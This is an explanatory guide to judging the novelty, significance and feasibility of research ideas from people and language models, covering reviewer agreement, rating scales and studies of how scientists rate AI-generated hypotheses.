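# How to assess the novelty and significance of research ideas from people and machines

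## What is being judged: novelty, significance and feasibility

A research idea is a proposed question or method, with a plan for testing it that no one has yet carried out. Scientists judge such ideas routinely, as when a supervisor decides which project a student should start or a funding panel ranks grant proposals. They mostly want to know whether the idea is new (novelty), whether it would matter if it succeeded (significance), and whether anyone could do it (feasibility).

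Until recently, research ideas came only from people, and fairly slowly. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate and evaluate text, can now produce them much faster. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in AI research. About 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. Expert reviewers in the same study spent an average of 32 minutes on each full proposal. At that pace, one person would need about 2,100 hours, or a working year, to review 4,000 proposals on one topic, and more than 100 hours to review the 200 distinct ones.

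Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI for Auto-Research* that automated research systems produce work faster than anyone can verify that it is correct or meaningful. They describe one system that writes complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) still treats expert judgment as the gold standard, but concedes that it is slow and costly and varies between experts.

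### The idea, the write-up and the study

Suppose a doctoral student proposes using a language model to draft and check the discharge summary that a patient takes home from hospital. After writing the draft, the model writes a question about each drug and dose in it, answers the questions from the patient's record without looking at the draft, and corrects the draft wherever the answers differ from it. To test the method, pharmacists would count the medication errors in summaries produced with and without the checking step.

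The idea here is the checking procedure, the claim that it reduces errors, and the plan to test that claim. The write-up is the few pages in which the student explains the idea. The study is the finished work, with the pharmacists' counts and a conclusion. Someone rating the idea has only the write-up to go on, and a good write-up can make a weak idea seem somewhat stronger. A rating of the study also depends on other things, such as how carefully the student ran it and whether the data were any good.

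Si and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. Researchers can signal quality by adding examples and implementation details, so every writer, human or machine, had to fill in the same template, covering the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one format and tone (style normalisation), and one author checked that the human proposals had kept their content.

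Other rating schemes judge the write-up as well as the idea. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), which presents a system for generating research ideas, includes among its questions about novelty whether the proposal adequately references related work. A student could add missing references in an afternoon without changing the idea.

### New compared with what?

Novelty is how far an idea departs from earlier work, so a novelty rating means little unless we know which earlier work the idea was compared with. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates psychological creativity, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where as far as we know no one has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's comparison is imaginative, but Shakespeare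 made it first, so it is creative only in the psychological sense. That sense matters to a psychologist studying how people think, but a funder needs to know whether anyone has had the idea before.

An idea can also be new to the judge, rather than to its author or to all of history. Chan and Schunn (2023), in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, asked experts how surprising they found each idea, and reserved the lowest score for obvious solutions and duplicates of something the expert already knew. The score therefore depends on the expert's knowledge, so a well-read judge will score the same idea lower than a judge who has missed the relevant papers, and both will have answered correctly. Patent law uses another standard, an imagined competent specialist. Boden (2009) notes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that an invention must not be "obvious to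 a person skilled in the art".

One solution is to list the papers an idea is compared with. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) retrieves the papers most relevant to an idea and counts the idea as novel if it differs from each of them in at least its purpose, its mechanism or its method of evaluation.

The earlier paper that threatens the discharge-summary idea's claim to novelty is Chain-of-Verification, published by Dhuliawala and colleagues in 2023 and given by Si and colleagues to their participants as an example proposal. In it, a language model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the facts, answers them without seeing the draft, and revises. The student's idea uses the same mechanism, so a judge looking for a new method should call it old. It probably still counts as new under the rule about purpose, mechanism and evaluation, because the earlier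 work dealt with general factual questions and short biographies rather than preventing medication errors. Under this generous rule, almost any known method counts as new when someone moves it to a new setting, and so does an outright copy if the search misses the original.

The comparison set also needs a cutoff date. Si and colleagues told reviewers to count every paper that had appeared online before July 2024. Kuzmickaja, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *In Need of Creative Mobile Service Ideas?*, had a harder task because they were rating ideas for mobile-phone services that Finnish children and adults had written down in 2006, before the iPhone. They had their raters study the specifications of two best-selling Nokia phones from that year to learn what was already available.

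Even with the comparison set fixed, people can mean different things by "original". Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, split originality into uncommonness (few people would think of it), remoteness (it is far from everyday ideas) and cleverness. They asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems, and showed about half of them three scored examples first. That group's originality scores followed remoteness less closely, and their written explanations contained fewer comparisons with other ideas. The researchers suggest that raters without examples have to search their memories for something to compare with, which pushes them towards asking how unusual the solution is. Seeing examples changed what raters paid attention to but made their ratings hardly any more accurate.

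### Significance and feasibility

Significance is how much the result would matter to the field or the world if the idea succeeded. Chan and Schunn, who call this "impact", told their experts to assume that the idea works and to leave implementation aside. For the discharge-summary idea, a significant result might be a fall in medication errors from one summary in five to one in fifty, repeated at several hospitals, which would give hospitals reason to change their practice. A fall from 5% to 4% might still be publishable, but few people would act on it.

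Feasibility is whether someone can carry out the idea with the time, money and methods available. The obvious obstacle here is access to the patient records. If no hospital will let an outside language model read them, or if the student's funding runs out before permission arrives, the project is infeasible, though no less novel or significant.

Chan and Schunn studied 318 proposals from a website that invites the public to solve social problems. Panels of six or seven experts rated each proposal from 1 to 6. One proposal for making elections accessible, a long-term project to design an ideal universal polling place, scored 4.3 for impact but 2.2 for feasibility. Another, to have children accompany their parents to the polls, scored 2.3 for impact and 4.0 for feasibility.

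Across many ideas, a judge can learn almost nothing about whether an idea is feasible from how new it is. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Across the 318 proposals, the correlation was 0.00 between novelty and feasibility and 0.29 between impact and feasibility. Si and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between novelty and feasibility, and *InnoEval* (2026), which presents an automated system for scoring research ideas, also reports a slightly negative one.

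The reported correlations between novelty and significance differ much more. Chan and Schunn found a correlation of 0.25 between novelty and impact, while Si and colleagues found 0.72 between novelty and excitement. The two studies cover very different fields, but some of the gap probably comes from the questions they asked. Chan and Schunn's measure was whether a proposal would solve the main parts of a stated problem, while Si and colleagues' was how exciting it was to read about. People tend to find new things exciting, so an excitement score is a doubtful substitute for a judgment of significance.

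Whether an idea can be carried out is also confused with whether it will work. Chan and Schunn class the flying machines proposed before the Wright brothers as high in impact and low in feasibility, because they did not fly. But people built and tested some of those machines. For a research idea, it is better to judge separately whether it can be tested and whether it is likely to work, because an experiment that is easy to run but likely to fail calls for a different decision from one that nobody can run.

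### Two rating schemes

*Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* (Dean, Hender and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 90 studies of creativity and idea generation and found that researchers used the same words for different things. Some called an idea creative if it was novel, while others also required it to be effective and possible to implement. Dean and colleagues proposed four dimensions, each with two parts, and described each level of the scales.

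- **Novelty** combines originality with "paradigm relatedness", meaning how far the idea would change the accepted way of doing things. In the version that Kuzmickaja and colleagues used, originality runs from 1 (common, mundane) to 5 (surprising, ingenious, not expressed before), and paradigm relatedness from 1 (leaves current practice as it is) to 5 (breaks or shifts it).
- **Workability** is close to feasibility: the idea is easy to implement and violates no known constraint.
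- **Relevance** means that the idea applies to the stated problem and would help to solve it.
- **Specificity** means that the idea is clear and worked out in detail. Dean and colleagues treat it as optional.

None of the criteria on this list quite captures significance. Relevance is the closest, but an idea can perfectly answer a trivial question. The scheme suits tasks where someone else has already chosen the problem, but choosing the problem is a large part of a research idea.

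Si and colleagues modelled their form on the ones that reviewers fill in for AI conferences. It has five scales from 1 to 10.

| Scale | 1 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Many identical ideas exist | Notable differences, probably enough for a new paper | Very different from everything before, and clever |
| Feasibility | Makes no sense, or no one could run the experiments | Can be done with reasonable planning | Takes a few days and no advanced skills |
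| Expected effectiveness | Will definitely not work well | Decent chance of moderate gains on a few tests | Near-certain large gains on many tests |
| Excitement | No contribution the reviewer can identify | Enough for a major conference, with weaknesses | Would change the field |
| Overall | Critically flawed or trivial | Marginally above the acceptance threshold | Top 5% of published ideas on the topic |

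Reviewers also had to justify every score in two or three sentences and, if they scored novelty low, to name the similar work. This form does separate feasibility from the chance of success, but its scales are specific to academic AI research. On three of the five scales, a 6 means roughly "good enough to publish at a major AI conference", so the form largely measures what such conferences would accept. The feasibility scale asks whether a typical doctoral student could carry out the idea within one or two months, with generous access to commercial language models but few computer chips of their own. The discharge-summary idea might get a 3 on that scale, but an 8 from a hospital research department that already holds the records.

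Psychologists often use no written descriptions of scores. Laverghetta and colleagues describe the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate creative work independently and without set criteria, relying on their own sense of the field. With written descriptions, the reader at least knows what a 6 was supposed to mean, even if reviewers do not all use it that way.

### Scores, comparisons and the missing answer

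Both schemes use pointwise rating, in which a judge scores one idea on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two ideas and says which is better or more novel, without having to decide what a score of 6 means. But pairwise comparisons only rank the ideas, so they don't show whether even the top-ranked idea is good.

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same idea agree. Chan and Schunn obtained reliabilities of 0.57 for novelty, 0.65 for impact and 0.70 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect consistency, from experts who spent about four minutes on each proposal. Agreement was probably lowest for novelty because each expert was comparing the proposals with a different set of memories.

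Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. A panel that always preferred the longer proposal would be highly reliable but not valid, because it would be measuring length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, give the example of a benchmark that estimates the feasibility of an idea from how often other researchers have cited the papers related to each step of the idea. They point out that a much-cited method may be of no use for the step in question.

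Statistical significance is unrelated to the significance of an idea. A difference between two groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Researchers usually require that probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05. Kuzmickaja and colleagues found that the children's ideas averaged 3.31 out of 5 for originality and the adults' 2.18, with a p-value below 0.0001, so the gap is very unlikely to come from an odd sample of ideas. But two people supplied all the ratings, and a p-value doesn't measure whether their notion of originality was right.

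To assess workability, the same team checked whether anyone had since brought each service to market. Someone had done so for 81% of the children's ideas and 69% of the adults'. This is better evidence than opinion, but it is still imperfect because many workable ideas never reach the market, and the check was possible only because years had passed.

A supervisor or funding panel cannot wait to see how an idea turns out, so researchers have tried various substitutes for the true answer, which no one has at the time of judging. Some measure how far experts agree, ask them to compare ideas in pairs, or run blind trials that hide whether a person or a machine wrote the proposal. Others search the literature for earlier versions of an idea, or have language models judge it. Slower methods use outcomes. Researchers carry out the ideas, follow later publications and citations, or rank ideas using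 only what people knew at some past date and compare the ranking with what happened next.

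## How far experts agree with each other and with themselves

Experts who review the same research idea agree about it only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues measured this in their trial of human and machine ideas, where each idea had two to four reviewers. They randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of all the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed about which were good and which were bad. Agreement averaged 56.1% over 20 random splits, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is low, given that the review form described what the scores meant and the comparison left out the middling ideas.

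For comparison, Si and colleagues report agreement on finished papers at two large AI conferences. It was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for about 1,200 papers on language models submitted to ICLR 2024. They suggest that ideas are harder to agree on because reviewers cannot see any results. This is plausible, but the comparison with NeurIPS is loose. Nearly every NeurIPS paper had at least three reviewers on each committee, while half of an idea's reviewers often meant one person, and having more reviewers makes agreement easier. But the 66.0% seems to come from accept-or-reject decisions on all papers, including borderline ones, which makes agreement harder. In the conference's published counts, a second committee also accepted 99 of 195 accepted papers and also rejected 462 of 569 rejected papers, and the average of these two shares is 66.0%.

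### Reviewing the same papers twice

Those counts come from an experiment in which NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first such experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference on about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, picked at random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, in which neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same paper.

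| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Splits expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Most of the 77% agreement came from papers that both committees rejected. A paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

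The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the papers that both reviewed for the talks and "spotlights" that NeurIPS reserves for the best work, and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists.

Many of the split decisions were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues later asked the senior reviewers about them, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% of the answers, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

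Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the differences in the 2014 scores came from. Their model divides each score into the quality that all reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. Leniency had the smallest variance (a measure of how widely values spread), at 0.24, against 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for individual opinion. So even after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from individual opinion.

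### Grant proposals

Grant proposals are closer to research ideas than finished papers are, because no one has done the work yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers score 25 proposals that the NIH had already funded. The 83 ratings had a reliability of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. They concluded that a proposal's outcome depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it described. Hamilton (2018) reports one reason in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

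The reliability here is an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals:

intraclass correlation = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance between ratings of the same proposal)

It is 1 if reviewers always give the same proposal the same score, and 0 if two ratings of one proposal are no more alike than ratings of two different proposals.

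This definition also explains why the zero is misleading. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that all 25 proposals had won funding, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. If the proposals hardly differ in quality, the numerator is close to zero, and so is the reliability, however careful the reviewers are. Erosheva and colleagues also analysed 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. A single rating had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three ratings had 0.61. When they kept only the best two-thirds of these applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero.

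Reviewers can therefore tell good proposals from bad ones, but can hardly tell which of the good ones are best. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar result. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is a serious problem for funders, who can usually discard the weak proposals easily but must then choose among the rest.

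Significance and novelty are among the hardest qualities to agree on. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists each score three of 48 NIH proposals. All 48 projects eventually won funding, but for half of them the reviewers saw an earlier version that had not been funded. The average of three reviewers' scores for overall impact had a reliability of only 0.2. For significance, they estimated that it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. Restricted range probably explains part of the low agreement, since the sample contained no hopeless proposals.

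A much larger study has less extreme results. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 of them in their main analysis. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. As at NeurIPS, leniency explained little of the disagreement; they calculate that correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity would reduce it by about 1.5%.

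One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European Union research programme. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally of a high standard. But scores can be close together without being reliable. If nearly every proposal gets between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores will be close even if they rank the proposals quite differently. Among the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had both the smallest disagreements in points and the lowest reliability.

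In the mock NIH review, which had four panels, discussion made reviewers agree more with others on their own panel but did not bring the panels into agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards. Between panels that had discussed the same proposals, it was −0.05, about what chance would produce.

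### The same expert, three weeks later

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether researchers' opinions of ideas stay stable over time. In each of two rounds, 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University scored seven ideas from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated them on eight narrower scales taken from Dean and colleagues. Six were machine ideas tailored to the researcher's field. The seventh was a control idea, which the team had extracted from a published paper in that field and put into the same format. The researchers rated the same control idea again, unchanged, in the second round, typically 23 days later, and did not know beforehand that it would be repeated.

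The intraclass correlation between the two ratings of the control idea was 0.586, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. Here it measures how much of the variation in scores persisted from one round to the next. It probably overstates how consistently the researchers judged ideas, because they did not all rate the same control idea and some people score more generously than others. Someone who gives every idea an 8 without judging it would still appear perfectly consistent.

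The result is easier to grasp in points. The typical random error in one rating, known as the standard error of measurement, was 1.585 points. To find out whether someone has changed their mind, we have to compare two ratings, each with its own error, and the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points. About 95% of purely random differences lie within 1.96 times that amount, so

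smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points.

A researcher who scores an idea 4 out of 10 in March and 8 out of 10 in April may not have changed their mind.

Ratings on the narrower scales were no more consistent. On a similar measure, originality scored 0.60, ease of implementation 0.52 and clarity only 0.28. But the researchers' priorities seemed stable. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight scales contributed to the overall score and found no significant change between rounds.

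The study offers only weak evidence that standards moved in one direction, despite the word "drift" in its title. Ratings of the control ideas rose by an average of 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.12). In a separate group of 24 researchers who rated the same seven ideas twice, the average rise was 0.13, which was not significant either. The study is much better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that scientists as a group became more lenient.

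Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the machine ideas. A language model had generated 100 candidates for each participant, and an automatic evaluator had chosen six of them for the first round. The team then tuned the evaluator to match the first-round human ratings and had it choose six from the same 100 for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the control ideas, which no one had tried to improve, rose by 0.44. When the team subtracted each participant's change on the control idea from their change on the machine ideas, the machine ideas showed a relative loss of 0.16 points (p = 0.61).

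The tuning may still have worked. The confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is possible. The correction is also noisy because it depends on one control idea per person. Nearly half of the second selection had already appeared in the first, which left little room for improvement. Among the ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was again not significant. Still, without the control ideas, the team would have had no reason to doubt the improvement. Anyone who tunes a system to human ratings should probably include a few unchanged ideas in every round, since this takes little effort.

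### How many reviewers are enough?

The usual remedy for noisy ratings is to average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability R of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, which is near the top of the Norwegian range. Then 30% of the variance in scores comes from the ideas and 70% from error. If four reviewers rate each idea and their scores are averaged, the variance from the ideas stays at 0.30, because all four rate the same ideas. Their errors partly cancel, so the error variance falls to 0.70 ÷ 4 = 0.175. The reliability of the average is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.175), or about 0.63. With nine reviewers it would be 0.79, so reaching 0.8 takes ten.

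| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 4 | Average of 10 | Ratings needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 4 |

The formula can also be used to estimate the reliability of a single review from the correlation between average scores. In 2021, the average first scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.575. If each average came from three reviewers, a single review had a reliability of about 0.31.

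Few institutions use as many reviewers as the formula recommends. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but they used three to five. Reviewing machine ideas this thoroughly is even harder because there are so many of them. Si and colleagues' system produced about 200 distinct ideas on one topic, and reviewing each of them ten times would take more than 1,000 hours.

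How reliable scores need to be depends on what we want to know. To pick the best idea from a list, we need a dependable score for every idea. Much noisier scores are enough to tell whether 100 machine ideas are better on average than 100 human ones, because the random errors mostly cancel out.

### Good disagreements and shared mistakes

Averaging reviewers' scores treats every difference between them as error, but some differences are legitimate. If the idea is to have a language model check hospital discharge summaries, a pharmacist might give it 8 for significance because medication errors harm patients, while an AI researcher gives it 4 because the result would teach the field little about language models. The average of 6 represents neither opinion. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement can be a bad sign, because reviewers who are too alike will miss the same things.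 In their data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no one type of paper is always at a disadvantage.

This is a good reason not to aim for perfect agreement, but it justifies only some of the disagreement in these studies. Expertise and taste should not change much in 23 days, so they probably don't explain why the Duke researchers disagreed with themselves. When one committee spots an incorrect proof and another doesn't, the difference isn't a matter of taste either. As Hesselberg and colleagues argue, a funding decision is unreliable if it would change with a different set of reviewers, even if every reviewer had good reasons.

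It helps to ask reviewers for separate scores on each criterion, with reasons, as Si and colleagues did. The answers at least show whether two reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether an earlier paper already contains the idea, or about how much the idea matters. Forscher and colleagues raise the possibility of a lottery among all methodologically sound proposals when reviewers cannot tell which of the good ones are better.

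Adding reviewers does not remove an error that they all share. The Spearman–Brown formula treats all agreement among reviewers as reflecting the idea itself, whatever the cause. In Forscher and colleagues' study, for example, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count.

Suppose ten reviewers rate the discharge-summary idea for novelty, and none has heard of Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method that works the same way. Each might score the idea three points too high. If each reviewer's random error is about 1.6 points, as in the Duke study, averaging the scores would reduce the random error to about 0.5 points, but the average would still be three points too high. Adding ten more reviewers who have read the same papers would only make the wrong score look more certain.

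## What scientists favour when they rate ideas

Reviewers can share preferences as well as gaps in their reading, and a larger panel corrects neither.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such preferences in a real grant competition. A US medical school received 150 proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. This round of the competition asked for hypotheses and approaches, so the proposals were close to research ideas in the sense used here. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. Some evaluators had published on endocrine disease, some had only co-written papers with people who had, and some had no connection to the subject. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring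 them. They rated each proposal's impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10, so the score is closest to a judgment of significance.

### The most novel proposals scored lower

To measure novelty without asking anyone's opinion, the team had a librarian label each proposal with subject headings from the standard vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine. They checked every pair of a proposal's headings against PubMed, a large database of life-science papers, and calculated the share that had never appeared together. A proposal with 12 headings, about the average, has 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. If six of them are new, the share is 9%. The team ranked the proposals by this share.

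The measure captures unusual combinations of topics, which is only one kind of novelty. A clever new way to catch errors in discharge summaries would score low if earlier papers had already combined the same topics, while a senseless combination of two distant topics would score high.

After statistical adjustment, the most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64). Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score, but most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

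No one can assign novelty to proposals at random, so this result depends on statistical adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for each proposal's topics, length, references and figures, and for its author's publications and citations. They had all these details only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 scores, or about 50 proposals at 14 scores each. The unadjusted correlation between novelty and score was −0.03. The estimated penalty stayed between 2.7 and 3.1 points when the team added more controls, but the result needs repeating elsewhere because the penalty appears only after many adjustments in a small sample.

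The finding about expertise is firmer because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. The team measured how far the headings on each evaluator's papers overlapped with those on the proposal. Evaluators with the least overlap gave scores about 0.9 points higher than those with the most. Specialists were harsher on their own subject, the opposite of what we would expect if they favoured their field.

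### Three explanations

Boudreau and colleagues considered whether reviewers were serving their own interests, perhaps by holding back competitors. If so, reviewers should have been harshest on proposals that were both very novel and very close to their own work, since these are the most threatening. The data showed no such effect. Scores also changed gradually with distance from the reviewer's work, without a jump for the closest proposals, and the pattern was similar for senior and junior reviewers and for men and women.

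Scores were about equally scattered at every level of novelty and distance, which suggests that reviewers' uncertainty about unfamiliar work does not explain the change in average scores. Uncertainty alone should make scores more scattered without moving the average.

The team favours a third explanation, that expert knowledge has limits. Specialists know more ways for a project in their field to fail, so they find more faults. When an idea departs far from existing work, reviewers must judge it with knowledge that may not apply, and they misread it. This explanation fits the results, but nobody observed how the reviewers reasoned. The team also concedes that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average.

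Judges seem to like novelty when they recognise it, since novelty ratings rose with impact in Chan and Schunn's study and with excitement in Si and colleagues'. This is compatible with a penalty for novelty in the endocrine competition. A judge who rates an idea as highly novel has probably understood what is new about it, whereas a count of unusual keyword pairs also includes ideas that the judge found merely odd.

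Panels might add to the problem by the way they combine scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies disadvantage novel ideas, which rarely get high scores from everyone, by ranking proposals on a simple average. An idea that two reviewers think outstanding, with scores of 9, 8, 3 and 3, averages 5.75 and ranks below one with four 6s. This argument holds only if novel ideas divide reviewers more than ordinary ones do, and in the endocrine competition they did not.

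### Low scores are more persuasive than high ones

In many funding panels, reviewers see each other's opinions before they settle on a final score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this in two medical research competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, evaluators saw a range of scores, such as 1–3 or 7–9, that the researchers had made up but attributed to other reviewers. The evaluators could then change their own scores.

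Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. The study design may explain some of this gap, because evaluators who started near one end of the scale could mostly be shown scores closer to the other. Among proposals with middling original scores, which could receive either treatment, the average cut was 0.63 and the average rise was 0.56. The difference was larger when the team compared evaluators who had started from the same score, with a cut of 0.66 and a rise of 0.50.

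In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. One had given a proposal 5, saw scores of 1–3, and lowered the score to 3 after noticing that the applicants had not explained how they would control for an important influence on gut bacteria. The evaluator looked for a fault because of invented scores, but the fault may well have been real. Evaluators who saw higher scores were less likely to write about the merits of the proposal and more likely to say they trusted their first judgment.

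Lane and colleagues call a choice "conservative" when it favours proposals with few weaknesses. They did not test whether novel proposals lose more than others when reviewers exchange scores. Novel proposals probably would lose more if they have more visible weaknesses, as untested methods often do.

### Which machine ideas would scientists pursue?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists what they would do themselves, whereas a grant reviewer judges what someone else should do. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers that authors post online before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. The team then had 26 models propose hypotheses to solve the puzzle.

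Each participating author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible. After passing a short test on the rating criteria, the author scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for willingness to study it in a new paper. About 112,000 scientists received invitations and 6,749 took part, of whom 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled the people who did not reply in age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but the two groups may still have differed in their attitude to AI-generated ideas.

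Bao and colleagues compared the five hypotheses each scientist rated, which removes the effect of generous and harsh raters. With the other ratings held constant, a hypothesis that scored one point higher for probability scored 0.31 points higher for willingness. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13 and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. So these scientists liked novelty, but cared more about whether the hypothesis was likely to be true.

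Under the instructions, a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", so the probability score may partly measure familiarity. A hypothesis counted as feasible if someone could measure the variables and design a test, whether or not the rater had the money or equipment. The same person also gave all four ratings in one sitting, so someone who liked a hypothesis might have rated it as both more probable and more worth pursuing, without the first judgment causing the second.

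Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The team measured resemblance with a text-similarity score that equals 1 for identical texts. When the score rose by 0.1, rated novelty fell by about 0.32 points, while feasibility rose by 0.23 and probability by 0.34. Given the weights above, the drop in novelty lowers willingness by about 0.04 points and the rise in probability raises it by about 0.11. Resemblance added a further 0.13 points that none of the three ratings explains. One innocent reason might be that scientists already have the skills and data for studies like those they have just done.

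Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them about as highly as junior scientists did. The overall difference in willingness was small, at 0.16 points between the least and most cited scientists in a field. It came largely from the social sciences, where the team's estimates imply a gap of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 in the other three fields. Senior scientists may have been less willing because they already had enough projects.

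All the raters knew that the hypotheses came from AI because the invitation said so. It also said that some scientists in a pilot study had found such ideas thought-provoking, while others had called them plausible but vague. The consent page warned that some hypotheses might be intentionally weak. One page of instructions was slightly confusing because it said that a hypothesis might be rephrased from the scientist's own paper, but the rating page described each one as generated by AI.

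This disclosure could have raised or lowered all the ratings. Comparisons among one scientist's five hypotheses are less affected, since all five carried the same label. The finding about seniority could be skewed, because senior scientists may react more strongly to the label than junior ones.

### A quarter of the ideas were interesting

Research group leaders routinely decide which projects their teams start. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked 110 of them at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate ideas from a system called SciMuse. For each idea, SciMuse gave the language model GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by the group leader and by another researcher, and asked it to propose a joint project. The leader did not learn who the other researcher was.

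The leaders gave 4,451 ratings on a scale from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which went to 37% of the ideas, while 25% received a 4 or 5. Gu and Krenn treat interest as a sign that an idea deserves further thought, which is a lower standard than willingness to work on it.

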